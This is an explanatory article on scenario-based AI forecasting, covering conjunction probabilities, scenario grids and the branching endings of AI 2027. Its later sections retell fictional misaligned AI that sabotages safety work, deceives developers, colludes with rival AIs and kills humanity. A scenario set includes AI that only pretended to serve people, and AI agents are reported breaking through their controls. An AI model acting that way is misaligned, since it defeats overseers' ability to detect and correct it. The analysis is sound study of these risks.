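# Scenario-based forecasting of AI outcomes: branching endings, bull and bear cases, and how readers weigh them

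## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario describes one possible course of events. Military planners and oil companies have written scenarios for decades, and people who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too, often in sets. Some authors tell one story that splits into two or more endings. Others follow stock analysts and set out a bull (favourable), a base (central) and a bear (unfavourable) case. In both forms, the reader has to judge how likely each future is.

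Scholars do not agree on what "scenario" means. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, report "considerable self-avowed confusion" about it among their own colleagues. According to Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, this is partly because people confuse writing stories about the future with the much larger planning exercise around it. Confusion also arises because some writers call any picture of an alternative future a scenario, while others keep the term for stories. A table of growth rates for 2035 is a scenario only in the broad sense. That sense is more useful for AI, since a bear case may consist of little more than a few numbers.

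A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a range, that somebody can later check. The European Environment Agency makes the usual distinction that forecasts concern what will happen, while scenarios concern what might. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Readers can check in January 2028 whether it has. That outcome alone will not settle whether the range was good, because an event with a 40% chance can happen or fail to happen. A record of many forecasts provides better evidence, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks a survey of predictions for a single year.

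Many forecasts hold only under a condition. The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that some other event has happened. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a system by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. A reader who quotes the 60% without its condition would overstate the overall chance by 12 percentage points.

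Conditional forecasts are also the most directly relevant to policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change the odds. Decision-makers would rather ask how the expected path of AI shifts under different investment or diplomatic choices. Scenario writers can explore the same sort of question by telling two stories that diverge at a decision.

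### Why detail costs probability

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second given the first. For a longer chain one simply goes on multiplying:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Take an AI story with ten steps. A laboratory automates most of its programming, its research speeds up, a rival copies the method, a government steps in, and so on to the tenth. Let each step be 90% likely given the steps before it. The whole story then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps the figure is 12%. A reader could accept every single step as likely and still be wrong to expect the story. (The tendency to judge a detailed combination more probable than one of its own parts has a name in psychology, the conjunction fallacy.)

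In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell wrote a scenario in which oil stayed plentiful, and named it the "three-miracles" scenario. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that Shell's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in each individual oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all provinces at once. If there were three provinces and the finds were independent, the joint chance would be 0.3³, or just under 3%. If success in one province made success in the next more likely, the joint chance would be higher, though never above 30%, which is why the chance of each step must be estimated given the steps before it. The scenario also required producing countries to run down their reserves willingly, and no war, accident or peak in demand to call for spare capacity.

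However, a story's ending can be more likely than the story itself, because many different chains of events may lead to the same ending, and its probability is the sum over all of them. If the ten-step story above, with its 35% probability, ends with AI systems out of human control, then that outcome has a probability of at least 35%. It could be 40% or 80%, depending on how likely the omitted routes are.

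Eli Lifland, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific ones is valuable even when each is improbable. For example, the team made itself choose one set of goals for its fictional AI, and Lifland recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

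Lifland says that an author who picks the likeliest event at every step will write too normal a story. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. The likeliest outcome in any given month is that no such event happens, so the author will describe five quiet years. That is the most probable single sequence, at about 16% (0.97⁶⁰), while a sequence with one event in a particular month has a probability of about 0.5%. But that event could fall in any of sixty months, so exactly one event (30%) is likelier than none, and the chance of at least one is 84%. The most probable path is therefore unrepresentative. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team should perhaps have included more strange events, but noted that each would have given critics something to attack.

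### The most likely year and the middle year

A related difficulty is that a technology's most likely arrival date (the mode of the distribution) can be years away from the median, the date with a 50% chance on either side. The invented forecast below, set in early 2025, shows this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
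|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 8% | 11% |
| 2027 | 13% | 24% |
| 2028 | 11% | 35% |
| 2029 | 8% | 43% |
| 2030 | 6% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| Later, or never | 46% | |

The most likely single year is 2027, which makes it the mode. The cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2031, which is the median. The median is later because the distribution is skewed. AGI cannot arrive before the present, but it can be late by any amount, and the many small chances in the later years add up. The forecaster gives 2027 only a 13% chance, with an 11% chance that AGI arrives earlier and a 76% chance that it arrives later or never. A story set in the modal year will therefore probably turn out to be early, by its author's own estimate.

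The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, wrote in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that 2027 had been the team's most likely year for AGI, or mode, at publication. The median dates were 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story's original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and because it "would be annoying to change". Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, which exaggerates any postponement. The AI Futures Project called the comparison a mistake but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

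### Predicting, exploring and recommending

People write scenarios for different purposes, and a reader who misunderstands a scenario's purpose will also misjudge its probability. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, describes a common classification based on three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how can a specific target be reached?

In *AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and invited others to publish their disagreements so that people could work out years later who had been right. A scenario of this kind is a forecast in the form of a story, though readers have to allow for details that its authors never expected to get right.

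Exploratory scenarios answer the second question. They are usually judged by their plausibility, and Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) stress in *Polyscene* that a plausible scenario need not be likely. They require each story to be plausible, consistent with itself, relevant to the decision at hand, and a challenge to what the organisation expects. The set as a whole must also contain futures that really differ. Their software applies these requirements automatically. Starting from relations among six countries at the beginning of 2021, it produced eight possible courses of events, without ranking them by likelihood. Across the eight scenarios, five of the fifteen pairs of countries went to war. Three of those wars had broken out by January 2026 and two had not. A forecaster would count those two as errors, but a planner who wanted to be ready would care mainly that the set included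 the three that happened. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for AGI in a similar way, as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

A normative scenario answers the third question and shows what its authors think should happen. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The project's announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a prescription. Recommendation and prediction still overlap, because the plan has to be plausible enough to aim for and the story claims that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. A critic can therefore reject the recommendation, the expectation behind it, or both.

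### From RAND and Shell to AI

The formal use of scenarios began in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with military clients. According to the European Environment Agency, RAND's researchers described states of the world in which a weapons system or strategy would have to perform. The best known of them was Herman Kahn, whose book *On Thermonuclear War* contained a series of hypothetical wars. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* notes that Kahn traced these wars through to their casualties and to how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

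People assume that the future will carry on from the present even when they know it cannot. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) thought that a story was one of the best ways to loosen this assumption, and that it would also force analysts to deal with details they could avoid in abstract work. To critics who found such stories divorced from reality, Kahn replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". He considered plausibility a virtue but thought analysts should not keep to the most probable events, because history often takes a course that observers would have dismissed. He also admitted, in brackets, that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out, which is an important limitation for readers.

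At Shell, Pierre Wack and Edward Newland turned the method into a tool for managers. A first attempt in France combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of the country's oil regime, into four scenarios, but these were no help. Wack concluded that managers can't act on scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. The same objection would also apply to a bull and a bear case that differ in only one figure. In 1972 the planners wrote one family of scenarios that described a disruption of the oil supply and a second, which included the three miracles, that described how the world might avoid one. They meant the second family to be hard to believe, so that managers who expected business as usual would see how much had to go right.

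Wack aimed his scenarios at the manager's "microcosm", the mental model within which he or she makes decisions. Looking back, the Harvard Business Review (2013) held that scenario planning had never really been about predicting the future, which is only partly convincing. Wack did reject the search for better forecasts, but the planners thought the disruption family of scenarios the most likely, and by 1973 they regarded a sharp rise in prices as certain, with only its timing and size in doubt. They had tentatively expected the crisis in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

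Like earlier scenarios, AI scenarios are meant to change how people think, but they are written with much less reluctance to predict. Kokotajlo published his first in August 2021, and the AI Futures Project says that scenario correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. The later team had motives similar to Kahn's. Lifland told AXRP that many people said AI might take over but few had worked out what that would look like, and that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument.

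A story that makes a danger feel real may also make its outcome seem likelier than the evidence warrants, even though each added detail lowers the probability. Lifland's team had a similar worry, and wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. A second story might restore readers' sense of uncertainty, or it might only leave them with two vivid futures and no more thought for the rest. It is also unclear whether either form leads to better decisions, and Shell's history is not encouraging. Wack believed that the 1972 presentations had won over a large share of the managers, but found within months that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios have the same trouble turning them into decisions.

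## How sets of AI scenarios are built

Planners often build a set of scenarios with a method called intuitive logics, which grew out of work at Shell. They begin with a question about the future and end with four stories, one for each quadrant of a two-axis grid. Writers on AI use such grids too, although a set shown on a grid may come from a more complicated procedure.

### From driving forces to four stories

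*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in eight stages. Planners first choose an issue, such as the effect of AI on jobs by 2035. They then list the driving forces that could influence it and sort these into clusters. Each cluster is a diagram of causes and effects that leads to one outcome, which may turn out high or low. For AI and jobs, one cluster might connect chip supply, research funding and training data to how fast AI systems improve.

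In the fourth stage the planners write two versions of each cluster, leading to "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. They then rank the clusters by uncertainty and by impact, and the top two become the axes. An important force is useless as an axis if it is too predictable. The ageing of Europe's workforce, for example, will affect jobs, but it would look the same in all four stories. In the last three stages the planners cross the axes to form four quadrants, note the main features of each and write each one up as a story.

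O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* suggests that one useful pair of axes might be how quickly AI becomes able to do people's jobs and how quickly employers adopt it. One quadrant combines rapid progress with slow adoption, so companies have access to systems that could do most office work but make little use of them. Planners have to check that the parts of such a scenario can occur together. In this case, something such as liability law must hold employers back without also cutting off the investment that pays for the rapid progress.

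The four quadrants are rarely equally likely, even though the grid draws them the same size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rapid progress has a 50% chance, and that quick adoption has an 80% chance if progress is rapid and a 30% chance if it is not. The quadrant with rapid progress and quick adoption then has a probability of 40%, and the one with rapid progress and slow adoption has 10%. Slow progress with quick adoption has 15%, and slow progress with slow adoption has 35%. O'Reilly advises looking for actions that make sense in all four quadrants, then repeating the exercise with other axes. But an action that does badly only in the 10% quadrant may still be a good one, and the grid alone won't show this.

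### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a set of five AI scenarios in July 2025. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place the scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development. At the fast end of the first axis, AI that automates research leads to autonomous, general-purpose agents, while at the gradual end progress levels off and developers turn to narrower applications. The second axis runs from a single dominant actor to several competing ones. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate. The web edition, *The future of AI*, lists the assumptions behind each scenario and gives each one two endings.

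| Scenario | Main assumptions | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data run out, agents stay unreliable and investors lose interest | *A bright winter*: cheap, useful AI spreads slowly | *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers use a freely downloadable model without its safeguards |
| Big AI | Agents are capable but need supervision, and a few American companies dominate | *The agent economy*: growth, with European and open alternatives | *Silicon blackmail*: the companies use Europe's dependence to fight regulation |
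| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own development until an incident pushes governments to cooperate | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty licenses a few developers | *Unstable pause*: the US and China hold back their best models, then begin to use them |
| Arms race | The US and China treat AI as a military asset and cannot verify each other's projects | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan | *Multipolar world*: a blockade ends in an uneasy truce |
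| Take-off | AI systems take over their own development, and developers put speed before safety | *The cognitive revolution*: self-improving AI brings abundance | *Loss of control*: the AI systems only pretended to serve people |

The Centre for Future Generations built these stories with morphological analysis, a technique for combining many factors at once, rather than deriving them from the two axes. It explains in its account of the method that a two-axis framework could not handle enough factors. The team listed 25 factors that might change major decisions about AI. It cut these to nine, mainly by dropping those too far upstream in the chain of causes, such as a global economic crisis, or too far downstream, such as job losses. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a definition. Automated AI research counts as achieved, for instance, once AI agents can speed up the whole research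 process at least threefold. A clear front-runner is a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team checked pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. For example, it ruled out an American–Chinese arms race without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 of the 512 sets. It then grouped the remaining sets by similarity into about ten types, because it feared that more would overwhelm readers.

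Some of these rules are debatable. In the centre's own *Arms race* story, both governments launch their big projects in 2026 after a breakthrough in hacking, before AI has taken over much of the research. Another rule says that, without a treaty, no future can have both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China. The centre defines a narrow lead as less than one year, which, read literally, includes cases where the Americans are behind. The rule would then remove every future without a treaty in which a Chinese developer leads the world by a year, and the team may not have intended this.

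The team also left out scenarios in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale harm. It considered the harmful cases more relevant to policy, though it did not think the harmless ones unlikely. A reader therefore can't estimate the danger of such models by counting how many of the ten endings go badly. The centre considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

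Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The centre borrowed elements of the Delphi method, in which a panel gives its views over several rounds, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and joined structured sessions that November, and some sent further comments until April 2025. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but it added the truce after feedback that governments might act with more restraint. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the experts, so any agreement between this set and *AI 2027* is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

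The centre drew its numbers from the stories, with some help from outside projections. The computing power of the largest training run grows at a basic rate of 2.5 times a year in *Plateau* and 3.5 times in *Take-off*, slowing over time in every scenario. However, the published assumptions for *Take-off* give a rate of more than five times a year. If sustained for five years, a rate of 3.5 would multiply computing power by about 525, and a rate of five would multiply it by 3,125. Anyone checking the scenario against events would need to know which figure to use.

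The centre also estimated scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI systems on seven machine learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. For *Take-off*, the fastest of the five scenarios, it estimated a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025. This was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus, so forecasters there thought AI was about as likely as not to beat the fastest scenario on this test. This is only one measure in one year, but it suggests that the set did not extend very far towards rapid progress.

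### Which axes recur, and which futures are missing

The speed of AI progress appears in nearly every set. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, sorts its five scenarios first by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by the end of the decade. These three levels leave room for a middle course, which a grid made of two extremes does not. The scenarios also differ on other uncertainties, including adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The slowest trajectory, in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, includes *Slow Burn*. The other four scenarios are *Open Frontier*, *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*.

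The second factor depends more on the audience. The Centre for Future Generations writes for policymakers and chose concentration, while O'Reilly, writing about work, suggests adoption as a possible axis. In one scenario from the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025), AI progresses steadily but workers lack the necessary skills, and productivity grows only in patches. The choice matters for job losses, which the Centre dropped from its nine factors because they follow from what AI can do, whereas GO-Science treats labour displacement as an uncertainty in its own right. The GO-Science approach is probably better for a ministry of labour, since the same AI system could replace workers in one country and assist them in another.

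The most serious omission from a grid of speed and concentration is whether people can control the AI systems. Both endings of *Take-off* follow from the same rapid progress by the same companies, but they differ in whether the systems share their developers' goals, which neither axis measures. The chart also doesn't show whether China will invade Taiwan or blockade it, so the centre had to add endings to cover such differences. An earlier set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, lists safety as one of five uncertainties, along with capability, ownership, use and geopolitics. Crossing all five with two values each would give 32 stories, and even adding a third axis to the grid would double the number from four to eight. Planners who want a short set must leave out some combinations, and if they use a grid, they do so before looking at the alternatives.

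A grid also tends to fix each factor for the whole scenario, even though progress could be slow until 2028 and then very fast, or a dominant company could lose its lead. The Centre for Future Generations avoided this by drafting its scenarios year by year, much as the *AI 2027* team wrote forward from the present. Several of the Centre's scenarios share their opening years.

Even a thorough set of scenarios goes out of date. The Centre for Future Generations stopped adding material to its set in April 2025, after about eight months of work, so it could not take account of later events. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published in November 2026, gives business leaders different trajectories to plan around. Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton School, begins with the news of the previous six months, which pointed "in very different directions". In one incident, AI agents broke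 through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Searching for scenarios by computer

Abdelwahed and colleagues object that planners can't repeat a workshop every time conditions change, and that a workshop yields only three to five stories. Their program, Polyscene, generates scenarios by search. An analyst describes the present situation and lists possible events, with the conditions each event requires and the changes it causes. The analyst also limits how many events a story may contain. Polyscene then searches for all the outcomes it can reach within that limit, whereas ordinary planning software searches for a route to a goal.

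Two stories count as different only if they end with different values for the drivers, the factors the analyst has chosen to tell futures apart. The program therefore returns one story for each outcome. It discards a story if nothing the organisation cares about has changed by the end, or if the drivers end up where the organisation expected. It also discards any story in which two incompatible facts hold at once. Plausibility was harder to turn into rules. Abdelwahed and colleagues require every actor to have a motive for what it does, and every event to be causally connected to the rest of the story in some way.

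A simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972 shows how this differs from drawing a grid. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, so a grid would have four quadrants. With a budget of three events, Polyscene returns two stories:

- War breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo.
- The cartel splits, and the economy of the oil-importing country grows.

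A united cartel in a region at peace is left out because Shell expected it anyway. War with a divided cartel is also left out, because three events are too few to connect the war to anything that happens afterwards.

The search can handle far more drivers than a grid. In the study of conflict among six countries, each of the 15 pairs may be at war or at peace, which allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. But the program could reach only eight of these within its limit of five events, and none of the eight involved a war with China. A limit of four events gave five outcomes, and a limit of seven gave eleven. Much of what the analyst sees therefore depends on the limit, which is unrelated to how likely or how serious a war is.

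A second study, on shipping, shows the same weakness. Abdelwahed and colleagues started the program from conditions on 1 January 2021 and asked how trouble in the Suez Canal might affect a European manufacturer. In one of its three outcomes, container lines sailed around Africa while the canal stayed open, as they did from December 2023. The program had an accident block the canal first, but the actual cause was a series of attacks on ships. It also did not predict that Tesla, Volvo Cars and other manufacturers would halt production at European plants in January 2024 for lack of parts. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is more than five events, but the program produced no stoppage even when allowed seven.

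Cross-impact balance analysis scores how far each factor's state supports or hinders the others and keeps the combinations of states that fit together. Like morphological analysis, it gives end states without the events that lead to them. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor does produce sequences of events, but it favours those that analysts consider likely, whereas Polyscene deliberately avoids favouring likely ones. Large language models can draft a readable scenario in seconds. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that a language model can't guarantee that every step was possible when it happened, and they don't suggest a way to combine its fluency with their own checks.

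Applying Polyscene to the future of AI would be difficult. For the conflict study, the analysts wrote 65 types of event by hand, using an existing catalogue of how states behave. A comparable model of AI would need rules that experts disagree about, such as what a company must achieve before it can automate its research, or what would make a government take over a laboratory. The program would search the consequences of its rules thoroughly, but it could not return a future that they do not allow.

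### Asking for surprises

A set of scenarios may be too narrow because of a single word in the instructions. Planners who use intuitive logics ask for outcomes that are extreme but "plausible", because they think that asking for "probable" ones would tie people to past experience. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the wording matters. They recruited 264 university graduates through Prolific, a website for research participants, and gave them a short training session. The participants then studied cause-and-effect diagrams for Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom.

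Each participant saw a recent figure for both subjects (2,989 deaths in a month and a median house price of £264,244), then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later and for house prices a year later. Each group had to give either "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. The researchers measured the range between the high and low values. They also varied whether the diagram was simple or complex, which had no significant effect.

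Asking participants for surprising house prices instead of plausible ones roughly doubled the average range. The range for surprising values was £174,000 with the simple diagram and £213,000 with the complex one. It was £100,000 and £83,000 for plausible values, and £66,000 and £85,000 for probable ones.

The result for Covid-19 deaths is weaker. Surprising values again had the widest range overall, but the difference came from people who saw the simple diagram. Their average range was about 40,000 deaths with a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few very large answers must account for much of it. Among people who saw the complex diagram, the range was slightly narrower for surprising values (10,120) than for plausible ones (10,739). Derbyshire and colleagues report a p-value of 0.030 for the overall difference between surprising and plausible values. This appears to be one-sided,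 and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

"Plausible" produced a significantly wider range than "probable" only for house prices, and even that difference would not be significant on a two-sided test. In a later questionnaire, participants clearly distinguished surprise from plausibility and probability, but some partly conflated those two. If planners do the same, a set of scenarios meant to be independent of probability may contain only futures that they consider fairly likely. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations that it judged implausible, and its fastest scenario matched the forecasters' median on RE-Bench, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it.

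A team writing AI scenarios could easily try the other word when it sets the ends of its axes, but the experiment is limited evidence that this would help. Participants worked alone for about twenty minutes on subjects in which they were not experts, while a real planning team may argue for several days. Derbyshire and colleagues also measured only how extreme the answers were, and a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow.

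## Stories with more than one ending

*AI 2027* tells a single story up to October 2027, whereas stories on a scenario grid differ from the start. A committee then votes on whether to keep using a dangerous AI system, and the reader chooses between a "race" and a "slowdown" ending. The *AI 2027* team finished one ending and then went back to add the other.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, work on the scenario began in early 2024, more than a year before its publication. Lifland wrote the first draft with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

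The AI Futures Project began with the months up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued period by period to an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and started again. It says it did this "many times" and was not trying to reach any particular ending. It also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies.

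Records of these games could show how often different players arrive at similar endings. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website that gives only its author's views, encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on the outcomes. But 25 games would be a small sample, and players may take risks that a real president would not.

The scenario's story is only partly based on its numerical forecasts. The forecast of computing power came early, and the team put its figures straight into the text. The forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that these later forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones, but that the team used them mainly to explain its reasoning.

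The AI Futures Project was also much less sure of the later chapters. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extended existing trends. In 2027, the fictional AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything, and the team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A change that takes one year in the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The fork comes near the end of this period, when the uncertainty is already very large.

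### The shared story and the vote

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds enormous data centres and trains AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI assistance. China merges its AI efforts around a company called DeepCent and, in February 2027, steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

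Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it, and it plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. There is evidence of this, but it is inconclusive. Agent-4's work on some safety tasks improves when random noise is added to the model, as though it had been sabotaging them. Tools that monitor its internal activity pick up a suspicious amount of thought about deception and takeover.

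In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers want to stop using Agent-4, while their opponents point out that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so changing two votes switches the outcome. The team thought the race more plausible, and the close vote is a detail of the story rather than an estimate that the endings are about equally likely.

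After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government. By the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control. American and Chinese AI systems encourage an arms race, then negotiate a sham peace under which both countries switch to Consensus-1, a system the AIs designed together to serve themselves. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

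The slowdown begins when OpenBrain investigates Agent-4. It stops the model's copies from communicating freely, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies, which contradict one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President has five rival companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

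By January 2028 OpenBrain has a model that really has the goals its developers intended, and by April it has superintelligence. China's AI is still misaligned and secretly betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. By about 2030 China has become a democracy after a bloodless coup, and a world government has formed under obvious American control.

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. In both endings, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty and create Consensus-1 to enforce it. The main difference is whether the American system acts in people's interests. Neither ending covers a future in which AI progress stalls or governments stop it for years.

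### Why the team wrote a second ending

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, the team kept the same branch point and looked for the most likely way people could still end up in control.

The first ending is thus a forecast of what happens next, and the second is a forecast of how things will go well if they do. The second can be correct even if success is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people keep control in 20% of the futures that follow the branch point, and that half of those involve a slowdown like the one in the story. The slowdown would then be the most common route to success, but it would have only a 10% chance from the branch point onward.

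In 2025 the team said they added this ending to show a more hopeful way things could end. Lifland gave AXRP a longer list of reasons, though he said he had some trouble remembering which had mattered most. He said the team wanted to describe success and find the decisions that separated it from failure. They also hoped to reach a wider range of readers and avoid looking overconfident.

The second ending was harder to write because, as the AI Futures Project team explains in *Footnotes*, it had to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". The team first tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe, but could not make the necessary international politics seem realistic. Lifland considered this failure a valuable result in itself.

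The team's difficulty in believing a longer slowdown is weak evidence about the real world, because they had fixed the starting point at October 2027, with a Chinese rival two months behind and no treaty in place. A writer who let governments act a year earlier might have found a longer slowdown much easier to believe.

### What a fork says about probability

Suppose the shared story has a 10% chance of happening and the race ending takes 70% of that. The race ending then has a probability of 7% and the slowdown ending 3%. The remaining 90% of the future lies outside both. (These numbers are invented, and the published votes carry no probabilities.)

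The 70% applies only if events reach the vote. If much of the shared story comes true, a reader might raise its probability from 10% to 40%. The two endings would then rise to 28% and 12%, but the odds between them would stay the same. To change those odds, the reader would need evidence about the decision itself, such as how a real company responds when its own researchers warn that a model is deceiving them.

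Even this calculation overstates the probability of the two endings, because it treats them as the only continuations. The committee could vote to slow down and still fail to make its AI safe, or vote to continue and keep control through luck. Suppose people keep control 10% of the time after a vote to continue and 40% of the time after a vote to slow down. The shared story's 10% probability then divides as follows.

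| Vote | Result | Overall probability | Published ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | People lose control | 6.3% | Race |
| Continue | People keep control | 0.7% | None |
| Slow down | People keep control | 1.2% | Slowdown |
| Slow down | People lose control | 1.8% | None |

In this example, the vote to slow down raises the chance of keeping control from 10% to 40%. Read side by side, the two published endings make the vote look like a choice between certain disaster and certain survival. A branching story can exaggerate the importance of the decision where it splits, even if that decision matters a great deal. Lifland told AXRP that all the authors would accept that the people in the slowdown ending could not be very confident of success.

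In the race ending, what happens after the AI systems take control is also uncertain. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and recalled that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Such systems would need very few resources to keep people alive, so even slight concern for humans might be enough for them to do so. The team therefore considered loss of control considerably more likely than extinction, which is how the story ends.

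The story leaves out other forks. The committee can vote only if OpenBrain catches Agent-4, and the AI Futures Project writes in a note that it is "very plausible" that a real company would not. Without a warning there would be no vote, and probably no slowdown. Agent-4 also thinks in a form that people can't read. If the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, the team says, developers would find misalignment much more easily and the whole story would be more optimistic. The first possibility raises the risk and the second lowers it, and both belong to the 90% outside the endings.

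The team says it explored many other branches and would like readers to write their own, starting wherever they think the story first goes wrong. Some readers did, but Lifland found the results less exciting than the team had hoped.

### Detail and surprise

A second ending doesn't improve the part of the story that comes before it. Lifland's warning about always writing the likeliest next event still applies to that part. An event with a 3% chance each month has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years (1 − 0.97³⁶), which is about how long *AI 2027* takes to get from its opening to an economy transformed by AI. A story covering that period without any such event would be unusual.

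The commentary on MIRI's site calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" for this reason and compares it to a building plan that allows for no delays. It also points out that surprises do not cancel out, because a hardware breakthrough might speed AI up somewhat, but a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could slow it down by far more. If so, leaving out surprises makes the story too fast on average, and both endings come too early. Endings set in different decades would have shown the uncertainty about timing better than two that branch in the same month.

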